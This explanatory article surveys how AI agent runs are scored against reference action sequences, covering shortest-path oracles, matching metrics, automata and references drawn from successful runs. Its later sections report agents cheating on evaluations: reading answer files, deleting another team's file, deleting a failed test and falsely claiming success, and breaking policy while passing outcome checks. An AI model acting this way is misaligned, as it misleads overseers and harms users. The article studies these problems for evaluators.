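It is easy to miss that a generated solution is longer than necessary. Here the generated solution takes seven actions, but two are enough. Using seven as the shortest path length gives UI-TARS a perfect robot-navigation score of 1, while using two gives it 2/3. An agent that takes all seven actions also scores 1 against the generated solution, when it should score 2/7.

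Templates can also differ in how much the agent must already know to follow them. In a shopping task, the agent has to find a work of fiction whose material is leather, but the material is shown only on the product's own page. The generated solution searches for fiction, opens the right product at once and adds it to the cart. An agent would need luck to finish in these three actions. The email solution's seven actions match a more cautious run, because they include visits to wrong candidates.

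### Searching for the shortest path

*DetourBench* computes the shortest path instead of relying on an author to find it. Each task is a finite transition system, a finite set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. A state records which resources the agent has opened, which credentials it has, and whether the task is in progress, completed or irreversibly failed. An action becomes available once the agent has opened the resource that reveals it and met any other prerequisites.

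A program first checks every state reachable in one action, then every state reachable in two, and so on until it finds one where the task is complete. The number of actions needed to reach that state is the minimum, *L*, and the sequence that led there is an oracle path. If a run stops before completing the task, the same search from its final state gives the residual work, *R*, the fewest further actions that would complete it.

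For a run that took *C* actions, the main measures are:

- attainment = *L*/*C*, for successful runs only
- progress = 1 − *R*/*L*
- excess = (*C* + *R* − *L*)/*L*

The refund has a minimum of five actions, so three possible runs would score as follows:

| Run | *C* | *R* | Attainment | Progress | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads two unrelated records and completes the refund | 7 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.4 |
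| Does the three lookups, reads one unrelated record and stops | 4 | 2 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Does the three lookups and irreversibly pays the wrong customer | 4 | – | – | – | – |

The last two runs both failed, but residual work shows that one was two actions from success and the other could no longer succeed.

*DetourBench* tested five models three times on each of 25 tasks, for a total of 375 runs. The tasks involve working through records from fields such as software, medicine and banking.

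| Model | Success rate | Average attainment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 0.890 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 0.803 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.0% | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 0.836 |

GLM-5.2 succeeded least often but ranked third on attainment. The attainment averages cover different tasks because each model's average includes only its own successes. However, GLM-5.2 also ranked third on the 13 tasks that every model solved at least once, scoring 0.851 against 0.829 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 0.824 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

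In one software task, all 15 runs succeeded, but Claude Opus 5 averaged 17.0 actions and GLM-5.2 averaged 21.7, compared with a minimum of 15. Neither model repeated an action or made an invalid call, so counting repeated actions would not have revealed the difference. GLM-5.2's extra actions involved unrelated software packages, fixes that it then rejected, and release information.

The attainment scores are close together partly because of the action limit. Each run had to stop after 1.5 times the minimum number of actions, rounded up, so no successful run could score below 0.64. The limit also affected the success rates, since 95 of the 99 failed runs ran out of actions, 47 of them within two actions of success. With a slightly higher limit, some of these runs would probably have succeeded and lowered the average attainment. The benchmark's developers also selected most of the tasks because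 the models performed differently on them, so the results don't show how often such differences occur in ordinary work.

### What an exact minimum requires

To make the search possible, *DetourBench* restricts its environments. Every action has the same cost and a predictable effect. An agent can open any resource it has discovered without navigating back to it. Everything the agent has learned or unlocked stays available while the task is open. The only irreversible mistake is a wrong final decision, which ends the run.

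The environments are also small, each with between 16 and 62 resources and actions. The largest search generated 13,541 states and took about a quarter of a second. But a state includes the set of resources the agent has opened, so the number of possible states can grow quickly. If an agent could open 40 resources in any order, there would be 2⁴⁰ possible sets, or about 1.1 trillion. The 25 tasks require a minimum of between 9 and 20 actions, so most are too short to count as long-horizon.

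Even an exact search depends on someone specifying the task correctly. If the author of the refund task forgets to make reading the policy a prerequisite for paying, the search will find a minimum of four actions, and the oracle path will skip the eligibility check. An evaluator who used that path as the reference would treat a corrupt success as the ideal run.

The developers checked for a related problem by removing each step of the oracle paths in turn and searching again. For 309 of the 314 steps, success became impossible. This shows that those steps are necessary in the model of the environment, but not that they are necessary in the real task. For four tasks, the developers also changed important facts in the records and confirmed that the correct decision changed as expected.

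### Why an all-knowing optimum is unfair

An oracle path always opens the right record first, because the search that produces it has access to the location of everything. An agent often has to open a record to find out whether it is the right one.

Suppose the customer in the refund example has four orders that look identical in the list, and the agent must open them to find the right one. If it has no clue which is right, it will open 2.5 orders on average, so even the best strategy needs an average of 6.5 actions instead of five. Its attainment will be 5/5, 5/6, 5/7 or 5/8 with equal probability, for an average of 0.79. An evaluator who counts the remaining 0.21 as waste would blame the agent for guessing wrong.

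*DetourBench* acknowledges this problem and limits it by requiring the oracle path to open all the evidence needed for the decision. The oracle path still never opens a wrong candidate, so the agent's excess actions include both poor planning and unavoidable exploration, and the benchmark doesn't separate them. Separating them would require comparing the agent with the best strategy possible given the same information.

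In an experiment in the same paper, models succeeded less often and looked less efficient on the same problems when they were given less information. In 40 problems, agents had to find which legal provisions applied, and could use a page showing the provisions as they stood at a particular time. Half of the 960 runs included a sentence telling the agent about this page. The page was available in every run, and the minimum number of actions was the same with or without the sentence. Without it, the success rate fell by 41 percentage points. Among matched pairs of runs that both succeeded, average attainment fell from 0.763 to 0.637.

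### When nobody knows the minimum

Nobody can search every state of the live internet. Jang and colleagues say they don't know the optimal number of steps for the tasks in *Odysseys*, so they can't use the shortest-path score from robot navigation. Instead, they divide the share of a task's requirements that an agent met by the number of steps it took, and average the result over all tasks.

The best agent, GPT-5.4, scored 1.15%. Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents need to become more efficient, but the score is hard to interpret without knowing the minimum number of steps each task requires. If a task requires at least 80 steps, a perfect run scores only 1.25%.

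The measure can also give higher scores to agents that do less. Meeting one of six requirements in five steps scores 3.3%, while meeting all six in 60 steps scores 1.7%. This seems to happen in practice. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (1.12% against 1.06%), although it fully completed only 10.5% of the tasks and Claude completed 44.5%.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a step. Jang and colleagues count each call to the model as one step, however many actions it contains. By that count, GPT-5.4 took fewer steps than Claude Opus 4.6, averaging 64.4 per task compared with 81.3. But GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per call, while Claude always took one, so GPT-5.4 took roughly 131 actions per task, about 60% more than Claude.

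## Scoring a run against one or many reference paths

An evaluator who has a reference sequence still needs a rule for comparing runs with it. A good rule would ignore harmless differences and catch faults, but the usual ones struggle even with the refund task. Suppose the reference trajectory looks up the order, the policy and the payment method, then pays the refund and sends the confirmation. Three other runs go as follows:

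| Run | Sequence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | policy, order, payment method, refund, confirmation | Valid |
| B | order, payment method, refund, confirmation | Faulty, because the agent never reads the policy |
| C | order, payment method, refund, policy, confirmation | Faulty, because the agent reads the policy after paying |

In all three, the customer turns out to be entitled to the money, so the end state is correct, but B and C are corrupt successes.

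### Comparing a run with one sequence

The usual comparisons give these results:

| Comparison | What it tests or measures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The same steps in the same order, with nothing added | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| In-order match | All reference steps in the reference order, with other steps allowed in between | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Any-order match | The same steps in any order | Pass | Fail | Pass |
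| Precision | Share of the run's steps that are in the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | Share of the reference steps that are in the run | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Longest common subsequence | Most steps that both sequences contain in the same order, divided by the length of the reference | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Edit similarity | Based on the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

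No row gives A a higher score than both B and C. Exact match and in-order match reject all three runs, including A, which is valid. Any-order match and recall detect the missing lookup in B but accept C because they ignore order.

Edit similarity ranks the valid run, A, below a faulty one, B. The table computes it as 1 − 2*d*/(*m* + *n* + *d*), where *d* is the number of edits and *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two sequences. Moving a step takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so A scores 1 − 4/12. Leaving out a step takes one edit, so B scores 1 − 2/10. The longest common subsequence has a similar problem because it gives A and B the same score, and A's score would have dropped to 0.60 if the agent had reversed all three lookups.

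Comparing the runs position by position would happen to rank them correctly, with 3/5 for A, 1/5 for B and 2/5 for C. But one harmless extra lookup at the start would shift every later step and reduce a valid run's score to zero.

### How tools and benchmarks use these comparisons

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers four ways to compare a run with a reference in its AgentEvals package. Strict mode requires an exact match on tool calls but allows the wording of messages to differ. Unordered mode requires an any-order match. Superset mode requires every call in the reference and allows others, while subset mode allows only calls that are in the reference. By default, two calls match only if their arguments are also the same.

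LangChain recommends strict mode when, for example, the agent must look up a policy before authorising an action. Strict mode rejects B and C, but it also rejects A because it fixes the order of the other lookups too. Unordered and superset modes accept A and C, and subset mode accepts all three runs. None of the four modes can enforce only the rule that the policy lookup comes before the refund.

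*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses exact match on tool names, recall (called inclusion in the paper), and a separate check of the arguments. Its exact match ignores arguments, so it would accept a refund of the wrong amount, and only the argument check could catch the error.

He and colleagues chose their tasks so that one reference would usually be enough. They removed tools that do the same job as another tool and used only two task structures. In parallel tasks, the calls don't depend on each other, so the reference is an unordered set. In sequential tasks, each call uses output from the one before, so the reference is a chain. The refund task mixes the two structures, and He and colleagues left such tasks for later work.

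Hartmann and Koller list other benchmarks that compare sequences. RestBench tests whether one sequence is a subsequence of the other, and m&m's computes precision and recall on the set of actions.

AndroidArena, a benchmark of phone tasks introduced in *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents* (2024), uses the longest common subsequence. Its annotators recorded the shortest solution they could find for each task and replayed it to check that it worked. The benchmark then computes three measures from the reference steps that the agent's run matches:

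- The task reward adds up the matched steps, with more weight on those near the end of the reference.
- The completion ratio is the position of the last matched step in the reference, divided by the reference's length.
- The reversed redundancy ratio is the length of the reference divided by the length of the run.

The benchmark's designers wanted to give agents credit for exploring before they find the right action. In their example, a run of thirteen actions contains five of the reference's seven in the right order, including the last, so its completion ratio is 7/7. The designers consider this run valid, which would mean the agent found another way to do what the two missing actions do. But the ratio would also be 7/7 if the agent had skipped those steps entirely. All three refund runs have a completion ratio of 1, because each ends with the confirmation. The task reward does penalise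 a missing policy lookup, but less than a missing confirmation, because the lookup comes earlier.

### A set of paths in an automaton

An evaluator can avoid rejecting A by comparing each run with all six orders of the lookups and keeping the best score. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) does this with an automaton, which consists of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. For the refund, eight states could record which of the three lookups the agent has done, and two more could record the refund and the confirmation. The agent could pay the refund only from the state in which all three lookups are done. Together, these ten states and the actions between them represent all six valid orders.

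In CORE, an action is a function together with its arguments, so paying $20 and paying $30 are different actions. As the automaton follows a run, it sorts each call into one of three types. A progress call moves it to a new state. A self-loop, such as rereading a record, leaves it in the same state. A harmful call is one that the current state doesn't allow, and the automaton records it but stays in the same state.

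CORE then condenses the run by dropping the self-loops, so a harmless repeated lookup doesn't lower the agent's score on most of the metrics. The reference paths, called golden paths, reach the goal without self-loops or harmful calls.

Condensation can hide the fault the evaluator is looking for. Michelakis and colleagues define a read action as one that doesn't change the state of the world. If the refund automaton tracks only the shop's records, all three lookups are self-loops, so condensation removes them. Runs A, B and C then all become a refund followed by a confirmation, and all match the golden path perfectly. To catch B and C, the evaluator has to make the automaton also track which lookups the agent has done.

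Michelakis and colleagues seem to have done this in at least some of their tasks. In one, the agent had to check whether the terms of service included a rule against fraud and, if so, enforce it. The agent enforced the rule without checking. The rule was in the terms, so the end state was correct, but CORE counted one harmful call and gave the run a Path Correctness of 0.50.

With the ten-state automaton, CORE's five metrics give the refund runs these scores:

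| Metric | What it measures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path Correctness | Edit similarity to the closest golden path | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Path Correctness–Kendall's tau Composite | Average of Path Correctness and how well the order of the shared steps agrees | 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Prefix Criticality | 1 minus a weighted share of harmful calls, with earlier calls weighing more | 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
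| Harmful-Call Rate | Share of calls that are harmful, after condensation | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Efficiency | Length of a golden path divided by the number of calls, including self-loops | 1 | – | 1 |

Prefix Criticality gives each call half the weight of the one before. Efficiency has no value for B because B is shorter than every golden path. The first four metrics now rank A above B and C.

B has two harmful calls although the agent makes only one mistake. After the agent skips the policy lookup, the automaton allows neither the refund nor the confirmation. Michelakis and colleagues describe a similar case in a robot-arm task, where leaving out one call to open the gripper led to three harmful calls. The Harmful-Call Rate therefore depends partly on how many steps follow a mistake.

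Because a harmful call leaves the automaton in place, an agent can also score higher by refunding a customer twice. In run C, the agent pays too early. The shop's refund tool sends the money, but the automaton records no refund and still requires one after the policy lookup. If the agent then pays again before sending the confirmation, the automaton counts the second payment as progress. The run now has one harmful call out of six instead of two out of five, and its Path Correctness rises from 0.67 to 0.83. An end-state check would catch the double payment, so evaluators should use one alongside these metrics.

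CORE is most useful when a mistake doesn't show in the end state. Michelakis and colleagues describe an agent that transfers money wrongly and then reverses the transfer. The final balance is correct, but a network failure between the two calls would have left the money in the wrong place. If the refund agent did the same before paying the right customer, an end-state check might pass the run, while CORE would count two harmful calls out of seven. In another of their examples, a farm robot overwaters a plant, but the only sensor reports whether the plant has been watered. The reading is the same as for the right amount, so only the list of calls shows the error.

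Michelakis and colleagues tested eight small models in simulated worlds with about ten tasks each, and compared CORE with the end-state check of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In the legal compliance and web browsing worlds, all the runs passed the end-state check, but Path Correctness averaged only 0.41 and 0.45 respectively.

Much of these gaps may come from runs that didn't do the task rather than runs that did it unsafely. An agent that only has to read web pages will usually leave the end state correct even if it does nothing. The leaderboard also checks whether a run contains the calls needed to produce the answer, and only 43.6% of the legal runs and 57.6% of the browsing runs passed that check.

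They also propose adding references made from the agent's own run. A program deletes each harmful call or replaces it with a permitted read, then completes the repaired run along a golden path where possible. In their example, a run of four calls, one of them harmful, is one edit away from a golden path of three and scores 0.75. Replacing the harmful call with a read produces a reference of four calls. The run is still one edit away, but its score rises to 0.78 because the reference is longer. The agent's behaviour hasn't improved, so the higher score shouldn't count as evidence of a safer run.

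### Following a run down a tree

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, first identify by hand which tools need output from which others. A program then lists every order of calls that respects these dependencies, including orders in which the agent calls several tools at once, and arranges them in a decision tree.

Their example is a presentation about the year's most popular film. The agent has to create the presentation, find the film in a ranking, get details about it and make the slides. It needs the ranking before the details, and both the details and the empty presentation before the slides. There are five possible paths:

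| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | create | ranking | details | slides |
| 2 | ranking | create | details | slides |
| 3 | ranking | details | create | slides |
| 4 | create and ranking | details | slides | |
| 5 | ranking | create and details | slides | |

After each action, the program removes the paths that no longer match the run. If the agent looks up the ranking first, paths 2, 3 and 5 remain. If it then creates the presentation, only path 2 is left. If an action matches none of the remaining paths, the comparison ends and the run fails. Yu and colleagues report the share of runs that complete a valid path (the success rate) and the share that do so with the fewest tool calls (the optimality rate).

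This method scores all three refund runs correctly, provided the evaluator lists the policy lookup as a dependency of the refund. That dependency comes from the written procedure, so a program that checked only which outputs feed which inputs would miss it and accept run C. Run A stays on the tree until the end. Runs B and C leave it at their third step, when the agent pays without having read the policy, so the evaluator also learns where the fault occurred. Yu and colleagues contrast this method with WorfBench and TaskBench, which measure how similar an agent's plan is to an annotated graph but don't determine whether the plan is correct.

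The tree is stricter than CORE about extra steps. If the agent reopens the order to check the amount, or mistypes an order number and tries again, its action matches no branch and the run fails. CORE would drop the repeated lookup as a self-loop.

### Where listing paths stops working

Even three interleaved refunds have far too many paths to list, as counted earlier. An automaton for them needs only 1,000 states, one for each combination of the three customers' states, with ten possible states per customer.

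Michelakis and colleagues still supply a list of golden paths with each automaton, but an evaluator could compute the edit distance without one. A program can search over pairs of a position in the run and a state in the automaton for the fewest edits needed to reach the end of both. A fifteen-step run has 16 positions and the automaton has 1,000 states, so there are only 16,000 pairs. With ten customers, however, the automaton would have ten billion states, while the written procedure would still have only four ordering rules per customer.

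Free text is hard to score even in short tasks. If the agent sends the confirmation by calling a tool with the message as an argument, AgentEvals in its default setting will reject any wording that differs from the reference. Path Correctness also treats a call with different arguments as a completely different action. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *LlamaTouch* that searching an app store for "Excel" or "Microsoft Excel" finds the same app. An evaluator can compare meaning instead of wording, but then has to decide how much difference to accept. A loose comparison might accept a confirmation that gives the wrong amount.

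Some tools accept so many inputs that nobody can list every possible action. Hartmann and Koller give search queries in ordinary language and valid Python programs as examples. If the refund agent can run code, it can do all three lookups in one script, which it can write in countless ways. The evaluator could record the script's calls to the shop's systems instead of the script itself. This works as long as the agent can reach the data only through calls that the evaluator can see.

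Michelakis and colleagues acknowledge that their automata may not scale to complicated environments. They also note that a list of calls can't capture some effects, such as timing within a call or the quality of the user's experience.

### How often path matching rejects valid runs

In their survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, Tang and colleagues write that path matching often has a high false rejection rate, and that people usually judge more runs successful than it does. They cite two studies, *LlamaTouch* and *Android in the Wild*, but only *LlamaTouch* provides a clear measurement.

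Zhang and colleagues ran four agents on 496 Android tasks, and people judged 121 of the runs successful. None of the 121 passed exact match with a recorded solution, and one passed in-order match, which allows extra actions between the recorded ones.

| Method | Successful runs recognised, out of 121 |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 |
| In-order match | 1 |
| Required screens and conditions | 96 |

The last row shows Zhang and colleagues' proposed method, which tests whether the run passes through certain states. It also has the opposite problem, since their figures imply that it accepted 75 runs that people had judged unsuccessful.

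The tasks averaged only about seven steps, so the number of possible orders can't be the only reason for the high rate of false rejection. Zhang and colleagues describe a car rental search with three filters that the agent can apply in any order. They also describe taps that work despite falling outside the area marked in the recording, and search terms that differ in wording but find the same result. They don't report how many rejections had each cause. Matching tool calls instead of taps would avoid some of these problems and probably lower the rate of false rejection.

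The same experiment shows why overall accuracy is a poor way to assess a matching method. Exact match agreed with the human verdict on about 94% of all runs, but only because it rejected every run and the agents usually failed. Its agreement with people will fall as agents improve.

In *Android in the Wild*, Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) showed an agent recorded screens one at a time and compared each action it chose with the one a person had taken. Two taps matched if the distance between them was at most 14% of the screen, or if both fell within the enlarged area of the same interface element. Scrolls matched if they went along the same axis. The partial score was the share of actions that matched, and a complete match required all of them to match.

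For one agent, Rawles and colleagues also had people judge an average of 86.5 runs from each of four test sets. The human scores were typically higher than the rate of complete matches, because a task often has several valid actions at the same point. For example, the phone's back button and an app's own back button can do the same thing but are in different places on the screen. Rawles and colleagues therefore call the rate of complete matches a lower bound on the true success rate. That is reasonable for their results but not guaranteed in general, because a tolerance of 14% of the screen can also accept a tap on the wrong button.

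More recent results from *TRAJECT-Bench* suggest the same for tool calls. On its harder parallel tasks, GPT-5 mini used exactly the reference tools in 15.5% of cases but gave the right final answer in 38.0%. So in at least 22.5% of cases, its answer was correct even though its tools differed from the reference. Not all of these are false rejections. He et al. note that models sometimes call unnecessary tools, and can answer from what they already know after calling the wrong ones. An evaluator measuring waste or correct tool use may have good reason to reject such runs.

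A check that looks only at the end state can also depend on one expected path. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers examined runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified had marked as failures. One researcher found 37 runs that had actually succeeded and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. In one case, the agent had used shell commands instead of the graphical interface. In another, it had added a spreadsheet column in position D, but the script checked only column C. The researchers found no failures among the runs that the scripts had passed.

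### When the path is the requirement

Strict matching is right when the task prescribes the sequence. One of CORE's tasks is to lock the door and activate the alarm in that order, so an agent that reverses the two actions has failed even if the door ends up locked and the alarm on. Strict matching also suits procedures that fix every step for safety or legal reasons, and software tests meant to detect any change in a fixed workflow. LangChain recommends matching for well-defined workflows and notes that it is fast, deterministic and needs no additional LLM calls.

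A chain of dependencies can have the same effect without a written rule. If each tool needs the output of the one before, the agent can't change the order, and comparing sequences will produce few false rejections. The evaluator should still decide whether to allow repeated or unnecessary calls, because exact match rejects them and in-order match doesn't.

Often a task requires only part of the path. Some AndroidArena tasks add a restriction, such as finding the weather forecast without using the Weather app. GPT-3.5 opened the app anyway, while GPT-4 found the forecast in a web browser. The restriction rules out only that app, so checking whether the agent opened it is enough. Matching the whole run against a recorded browser search could reject an agent that used a different website. Similarly, the agent must consult the refund policy before making the payment, but can do so before or after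 looking up the order.

If the reference is correct and the comparison includes arguments, an exact match is strong evidence that a run is valid, but a mismatch is only weak evidence of a fault. An evaluator could therefore accept the runs that match and check the rest by another method. The more often agents follow the recorded path, the more work this saves. It would have saved none in the *LlamaTouch* experiment, where no run matched.

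## Taking successful runs as the reference

An agent that sometimes completes a task can supply its own reference. The evaluator runs it on the task many times and keeps the runs that pass the outcome check. If 20 pass, the evaluator can use one as the reference, require the steps that all 20 share, or accept any run that matches one of the 20.

Using successful runs as the reference saves labor, because nobody has to write a specification or perform the task by hand. Every recorded sequence works in the environment, since the agent has already executed it. The reference also consists of steps the agent uses. For example, an agent that fills spreadsheets with a script will produce a reference made of scripts, whereas the student-written solutions in *OSWorld-Human* mostly avoid them.

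### Finding where a failed run went wrong

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares a failed run with a successful reference trajectory for the same task. It calls the first action where the two differ a "decisive deviation" because only the reference succeeded.

Under this definition, a harmless step can count as the decisive deviation. If the agent looks up the order first in the reference run but reads the refund policy first in the failed run, reading the policy is the decisive deviation, even if the agent later refunded the wrong amount. Only the counterfactual test described earlier would show whether the step caused the failure.

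Cuadron and colleagues' statistical test doesn't look at individual steps. For each run on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, they counted the actions that change the environment and the actions that don't. They then measured how far each count was from the reference's. Here they seem to have used the benchmark's annotated solutions as the reference, not sampled runs. A logistic regression estimated how much each additional action of difference reduces the odds of success:

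| Model | Airline: environment-changing | Airline: other | Retail: environment-changing | Retail: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

If a run has an 80% chance of success, its odds are 4 to 1. Reducing them by 96% leaves a 14% chance, while reducing them by 19% leaves 76%.

Much of this contrast arises because τ-bench checks the final database. An extra refund changes the database and usually causes a failure, but an extra lookup can't change it. The counts also ignore what each action did. A run that refunds the wrong customer has as many environment-changing actions as a correct run, so it shows no deviation.

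Cuadron and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment in which a simulated customer had to confirm each environment-changing action. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58.0% to 68.7% with confirmation, and to 78.7% when the agent also got a reminder of the rules before each such action. But Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the safeguards on the corrected retail tasks, at 81.0% compared with 82.3%.

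### Giving failed runs credit for good steps

Successful runs can also serve as a reference during training. Reinforcement learning often rewards an agent only at the end of a run, so an agent that does all three refund lookups correctly and then pays the wrong amount is penalised for the lookups too. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a successful run to restore some of the credit for correct steps like these.

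The agent attempts each task several times, and the longest successful run becomes the reference. A small model scores how closely each step of a failed run resembles each step of the reference. A step in the failed run earns credit if it matches a reference step closely enough and that reference step comes after all those already credited. Each reference step can therefore be credited only once, so the agent gains nothing by repeating itself. The run as a whole still counts as a failure.

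With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues' method had a success rate of 93.7% in a text-based household and 74.8% in a simulated online shop. The published rates for the method they extended were 86.7% and 65.0%.

Xu and colleagues chose the longest successful run as the reference because it has the most steps to match. When they used the shortest run instead, success on the household tasks fell to 91.7%. But they trained each version only three times, and the results varied by several points between training runs, so the difference may be due to chance. The longest run is a reasonable choice for this purpose because a failed run is not penalized for skipping some of the reference's steps. It would be a bad reference for measuring efficiency, because it may contain many detours and every other successful run would look efficient by comparison.

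Using one reference also brings back the problem of step order. If the reference looks up an order before reading the policy and the agent does the reverse, processing the failed run chronologically would give the agent no credit for the order lookup. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by processing the steps in a different sequence. They also warn that a matching step may be irrelevant or harmful in its new context.

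### Corrupt successes

An outcome check lets through corrupt successes along with valid runs. To find out how common they are, Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, four times per task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then read each transcript, together with the policy and the task's correct solution. A run kept its success only if it met six conditions:

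*U′* = *U* × *PC* × *PF* × *EC* × *DF* × *UI* × *QF*

*U* is 1 if the run passes the benchmark's own check and 0 if it doesn't. Each of the other factors is also 1 or 0:

| Factor | Is 1 if |
|---|---|
| *PC*, policy compliance | The agent's actions follow the policy |
| *PF*, policy faithfulness | The agent describes the policy correctly |
| *EC*, execution consistency | The agent did what it told the customer it did |
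| *DF*, data faithfulness | The agent reports retrieved data, such as prices, correctly |
| *UI*, user intent | The agent respects what the customer asked for |
| *QF*, question fulfilment | The agent answers every direct question or explains why it doesn't |

Because the factors multiply, a single violation reduces the score to 0. A refund paid without an eligibility check fails on *PC*, and so does a much less serious policy breach.

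| Model | Domain | Success rate | Rate with all six conditions | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on success alone but falls behind it once violations count. Counting violations also lowers measured consistency. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

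Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. In some of the others, GPT-5 had flagged a harmless difference in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". The check shows that most of the reported violations are real, but it doesn't cover violations that GPT-5 missed, so the true shares could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and any leniency toward them would make its share look too low.

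Not all of these violations would end up in a reference action sequence. A reference that lists only tool calls would leave out false statements about policy or data, which made up 35% of GPT-5's violations on the airline tasks, 65% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 55% of Mistral-Large-3's. But it would include forbidden actions, which were GPT-5's most common violation. GPT-5 also repeatedly failed to make calls it had promised the customer, and the reference would lack those calls.

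One corrupt success can spoil the reference however the evaluator uses the sample. If the evaluator picks a run that skipped the policy lookup as the reference trajectory, exact matching will reject agents that do the lookup. If the evaluator accepts any run that matches one of the 20 successes, later runs can skip the lookup and pass. If the evaluator requires only the steps shared by all the successes, a single run without the lookup makes the lookup optional. When 5% of successes skip it, the probability that at least one of 20 does is 64%.

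### When the check or the environment is at fault

A faulty outcome check can pass only the runs that break the policy. Cuadron and colleagues found an airline task in τ-bench whose annotated solution sends the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wants neither. A run passes only if the agent breaks the policy by sending the certificate, so an evaluator looking for steps common to the passing runs would conclude that the certificate is required. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that annotation errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They corrected both sets and released them as τ-bench Verified.

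An agent may also pass without cheating and still not do the work the reference is supposed to show. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the example of a task to implement a core function that the environment already contains, so the agent only has to change one constant. They generate tasks automatically and test each one with an agent that did not help build it. If the recorded run shows that the environment has already done the intended work, they rebuild it.

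### Agents that cheat

Some agents pass by cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models' runs on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating when agents had not been instructed against it. Agents searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers in the evaluation system's files. Two earlier audits cited by Kouremetis found far lower rates. One found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, and the other, by the US standards agency NIST, found it in 0.3% of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST had people confirm each case it reported, but warns that its review tool may have missed others.

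Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports cheating in 0.8% of runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% by Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% by Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) puts the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Each model attempted 25 scenarios, with five repeats. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That run would pass a check that only measured free space.

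An evaluator can't use these rates to estimate how many successes in an ordinary sample are corrupt, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to measure cheating and the rates are shares of all runs, including failures. The problem may be less common in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. This figure is also a share of all sessions, and it leaves out milder cases. In one of the severe cases, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete.

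Cheating can also spread if evaluators show agents successful runs as examples. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on teams of agents that were told work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before agents could see their teammates' work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Evaluators should therefore check successful runs for cheating before giving them to agents to imitate.

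### Valid routes that the sample misses

Even if every success in the sample is valid, the sample contains only some of the valid routes. Suppose 5% of an agent's successes follow a particular route. The chance that a sample of 20 successes misses that route is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The evaluator would need 59 successes to reduce that chance to 5%.

An evaluator can estimate how much the sample misses, without knowing the missing routes, by dividing the number of routes seen exactly once by the number of successful runs. This is the Good–Turing estimate. If 11 of 20 successes follow routes that appear only once, about 55% of further successes will take a new route. An evaluator who accepts only the recorded routes will falsely reject the valid runs among those successes.

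This works because each of the 20 successes can be treated as a new run and compared with the other 19. Eleven of them (55%) took a route that none of the others took, so the next success should take a new route about as often.

These numbers are realistic even for the refund task. If an agent were equally likely to use any of the 36 correct sequences counted earlier, 20 successful runs would contain 15 or 16 different sequences on average. About 12 of those would appear only once, and the next successful run would have a 57% chance of following a new sequence.

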